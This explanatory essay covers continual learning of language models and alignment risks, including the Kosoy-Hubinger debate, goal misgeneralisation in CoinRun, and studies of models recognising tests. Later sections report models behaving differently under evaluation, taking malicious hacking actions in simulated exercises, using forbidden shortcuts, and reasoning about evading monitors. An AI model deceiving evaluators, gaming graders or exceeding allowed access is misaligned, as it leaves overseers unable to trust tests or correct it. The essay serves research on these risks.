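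The models may have forgotten little because about 60–70% of the web addresses in the new data had already appeared in earlier collections, so the update included a kind of accidental replay of earlier data. A single update also gives a model less opportunity to forget than the 113 updates in TiC-LM.

Five of the six models also improved on questions from pages published after the update's last training text, and the average gain was 0.028. The update therefore probably taught them something more lasting than the facts in its training text, though the later pages could also refer back to events which that text covered.

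For two of the three models tested, updating on six billion tokens of high-quality text worked as well as updating on 40 billion tokens of more mixed quality. Six billion tokens is about 0.04% of Llama-3.1-8B's original training text. Most of the improvement came in the first third of the update. But models that had already trained on a lot of text for their size generally gained less, and the smallest Llama model became slightly worse.

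Many individual answers also change in ways the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions from after its cutoff, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Across 191 such comparisons, each additional correct answer gained went with the loss of about 0.6 correct ones. Some of these changes are probably different guesses. A model that guesses at random both times will go from right to wrong on a quarter of true-or-false questions without forgetting anything.

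An updated model can fail on cases that the old one handled correctly, even if its average score is higher. The old model's test results don't apply to the new one, so a lender that updates its model every month needs recent loans with known outcomes to test each version.

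## Would continued learning prevent harmful failures in AI systems?

Regular updating can keep a model accurate on average, but the model can still make a disastrous error. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about how much continued learning helps with such errors. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argues that a system must always be able to get corrections. Evan Hubinger, who studies how trained models can end up with unintended goals, argues that continued learning changes the risk very little.

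### Kosoy's case for staying online

Kosoy starts from Solomonoff's predictor, which repeatedly becomes less certain that the next bit will be zero, even after a long run of zeros. She expects any learner that favors simple explanations to behave similarly, working well in familiar conditions and then failing when it reaches a new kind of situation. These failures become rarer with more learning, but nobody can show that no more will occur.

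Kosoy concludes that the source of correct answers must stay available so that the system can consult it whenever it reaches such a point. Developers could in theory disconnect the source once the system had a complete and accurate model of it, but she expects the system to approach that state very slowly, and developers would struggle to tell whether it had reached it. The system might never reach that state if its computer is too small to hold a full model of the people it learns from, and such a computer could still be powerful enough to transform the world.

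Kosoy also thinks that trial and error will mislead developers. As they fix each failure, they will see longer and longer periods of good behaviour, which will look like growing robustness. AI could go from below human ability to far above it during one of those periods, and the next failure might then be impossible to contain.

This is an argument by analogy, and no theorem extends it to neural networks. Even simple predictors don't all have these recurring doubts. Laplace's rule, for example, makes narrower assumptions and doesn't have them. Kosoy accepts that practical algorithms would converge faster but still expects them to be very slow. Doubt is also safer than confident error, because a system that is unsure can ask. In the switch example, the learner had no warning at step 501 and was confidently wrong.

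### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger made the opposing case in a separate discussion. An online learner's prediction at step $t$ comes from a function built on the first $t-1$ answers. Hubinger points out that this is the same as training on steps 1 to $t-1$ and deploying the result at step $t$. So $n$ steps of online learning are no more likely to give a model the intended goal than $n$ steps of ordinary training. The main difference is that ordinary training usually takes place in a closed environment, while an online learner makes its mistakes in the real world. Hubinger thinks this makes online learning more dangerous.

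Online learning lets developers correct the model after step $t$, but by definition, later correction can't undo a catastrophe. In the switch example, the online learner makes far fewer mistakes than the frozen one, but both are wrong at step 501. If that single mistake does irreparable harm, being more accurate afterward doesn't help. Another participant added that the harm needn't be global, because a model that disrupts its own training at step $t$ will never receive the correction.

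Hubinger's questioner was mainly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal behaves well so that its developers won't change it. If developers can modify the model at any moment, it has more reason to keep behaving well. Hubinger conceded that online learning might make it harder for such a model to act against its developers. But he wasn't sure that delaying such action would be better, since an early failure that people can recover from would be a useful warning. He also expected a deceptive model to act eventually, even if it had to pick a moment at random. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of acting each day, for example, it would be 84% likely to act within five years.

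### Where they disagree

The two positions are partly compatible. Kosoy argues that access to corrections is necessary, and Hubinger argues that corrections after the fact are not enough. A system that asks before taking an irreversible step can avoid harm that a later correction would be too late to prevent. However, the system has to detect that it needs to ask, and a deceptive model would have no reason to ask.

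Continued learning limits the total damage from failures that people can recover from, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting. If people can't recover from the failures, the model must never make even one serious error.

Kosoy and Hubinger also disagree about whether developers can get a worst-case guarantee, meaning assurance that no input will make a model act catastrophically. Hubinger thinks they can, by training the model on situations designed to make it fail and using tools that reveal its internal workings. With such a guarantee, developers could safely freeze the model. Kosoy's argument implies that they could hardly ever know a model was safe to freeze.

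Hubinger's questioner was also pessimistic about worst-case guarantees and preferred to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Hubinger had made such estimates but warned that they rely on an i.i.d. assumption that is very hard to satisfy. A model that was never in a position to gain from misbehaving during training may be in one after deployment.

### A goal that fits only the training data

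A model can acquire the wrong goal without any deception. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by rewarding some outcomes of its actions. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin.

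The researchers trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent's skill, but not its goal, carried over to the new levels.

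The goals "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level. They also earn the same reward on similar held-out levels, so testing on more of those levels wouldn't reveal which goal the system learned. The difference shows up under covariate shift, on levels that the training data didn't cover at all.

Further tests showed that the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right, rather than to "go to the end". The critic, a separate part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. But when the wall was passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

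To separate goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent pursues some goal $R$, and the other is that it follows some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it observes. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little reward on the new levels and that, on average,

$$\sum_R \eta(R)\,p(\tau\mid R)>\sum_d \eta(d)\,p(\tau\mid d),$$

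where $\eta$ is the weight given to each goal or rule beforehand. The researchers calculated both sums for artificial paths on a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position was millions of times as likely under the first explanation. A path that mostly wandered at random was more likely under the second. In large environments the sums quickly become too hard to compute.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the test levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent kept learning on the test levels without any information about rewards and still generalised to the right goal. Self-adaptive learning worked in this case, although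 in general new inputs can't determine which goal was intended.

Varying the training levels works if developers know which feature to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered. After a few lost games, continued rewards would teach it which one mattered. That supports online learning for recoverable errors, but it doesn't address Hubinger's objection about irreversible ones.

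### When a model can tell a test from real use

Test results can also mislead if a model can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model causes harm in 5% of real cases but never in a case it identifies as a test. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the i.i.d. calculation would put its failure rate below about 0.03%, less than a hundredth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The test cases might look real to the people who wrote them, since one small detail may be enough for the model to identify a test.

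Some difference between testing and deployment is unavoidable because a safe test must prevent real damage. A model that could detect this difference might behave well until it had a chance to do harm, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. Dropping the i.i.d. assumption doesn't remove this possibility. Solomonoff's mixture, for example, includes programs that predict correctly until a wrong answer would matter.

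Continued learning can fail for the same reason. Checking a random tenth of predictions limits a learner's mistakes only if the learner can't predict which ones will be checked. If it can, it may get all the checked ones right and never be corrected on the rest.

### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers scored higher than its predecessors.

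These scores limit what the total variation bound can guarantee. If the distance between test records and real ones is $d$, the share of tests above any threshold exceeds the share of real records above it by at most $d$. It follows that

$$\text{AUC}\le\tfrac12+d-\tfrac{d^2}{2}.$$

An AUC of 0.89 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.53. For data like these, the bound would allow a model's rate of misbehaviour to be 53 percentage points higher in real use than in tests, and possibly more. The actual difference in behaviour may be far smaller. Much of the distance probably comes from ordinary differences in content, since many of the tests are short questions and many of the real records are coding sessions.

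The scores also depend on how researchers measure them. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores. A set of questions chosen for one model underestimated other models' scores by up to 0.08. The method assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test.

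A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily consider the possibility unprompted. Developers measure how often it does by looking for mentions of testing in the reasoning it writes before answering. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples in an evaluation by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

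A model can also register that it is in a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found an internal signal in each that partly separated test prompts from real ones. Yet by the study's main measure, at least 94% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The signal's strength on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, although artificially strengthening the signal made some models mention tests more often.

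Even counting the mentions is difficult. Heidari and colleagues had another language model grade the responses from 0 to 3 and told it to choose the lower grade when unsure. For fine-tuned versions of two Olmo 3 models, only about 3–6% of responses scored above zero. When the same grader used a scale from 0 to 100, 57–67% did. Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so the figures may understate how often it recognises tests.

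### Does recognition change behaviour?

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. It describes this reasoning as harmless in itself but necessary for getting around monitoring and other safeguards. Heidari and colleagues' review reports mixed evidence that it changes behaviour. In tests by Schoen and colleagues in 2025, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. Both effects would make the models look safer in tests than they are.

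A model that recognizes a test might also behave worse in it, if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be open by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't yet tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

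A perfect test score can be hard to interpret for similar reasons. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden way to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made a substantial attempt to use it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's score may well reflect better training, but the models also reasoned about grading and oversight much more in this test than in simulated everyday work.

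Other evidence suggests that recognising tests doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models and simulated the results of their actions. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But among tasks where neither model mentioned it, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags. The models could still have recognised tests without mentioning it, and this could have affected the result.

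Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as it did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the method usually predicted the direction correctly.

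For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. One form of misbehaviour was 21 times as common after release as Williams and colleagues had predicted, mainly because the simulation didn't match real conditions closely enough. The study was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about three in 100,000 replies, so it could easily miss a rarer failure with severe consequences.

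Monitoring real use doesn't require a realistic test, but a model may still behave differently if it can tell it's being monitored. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever customers use it with tools, but treats this as a second layer of protection behind the model's own alignment. If the monitor detects an irreversible action only after Astra has taken it, a later update can stop Astra from repeating it but can't undo the harm.
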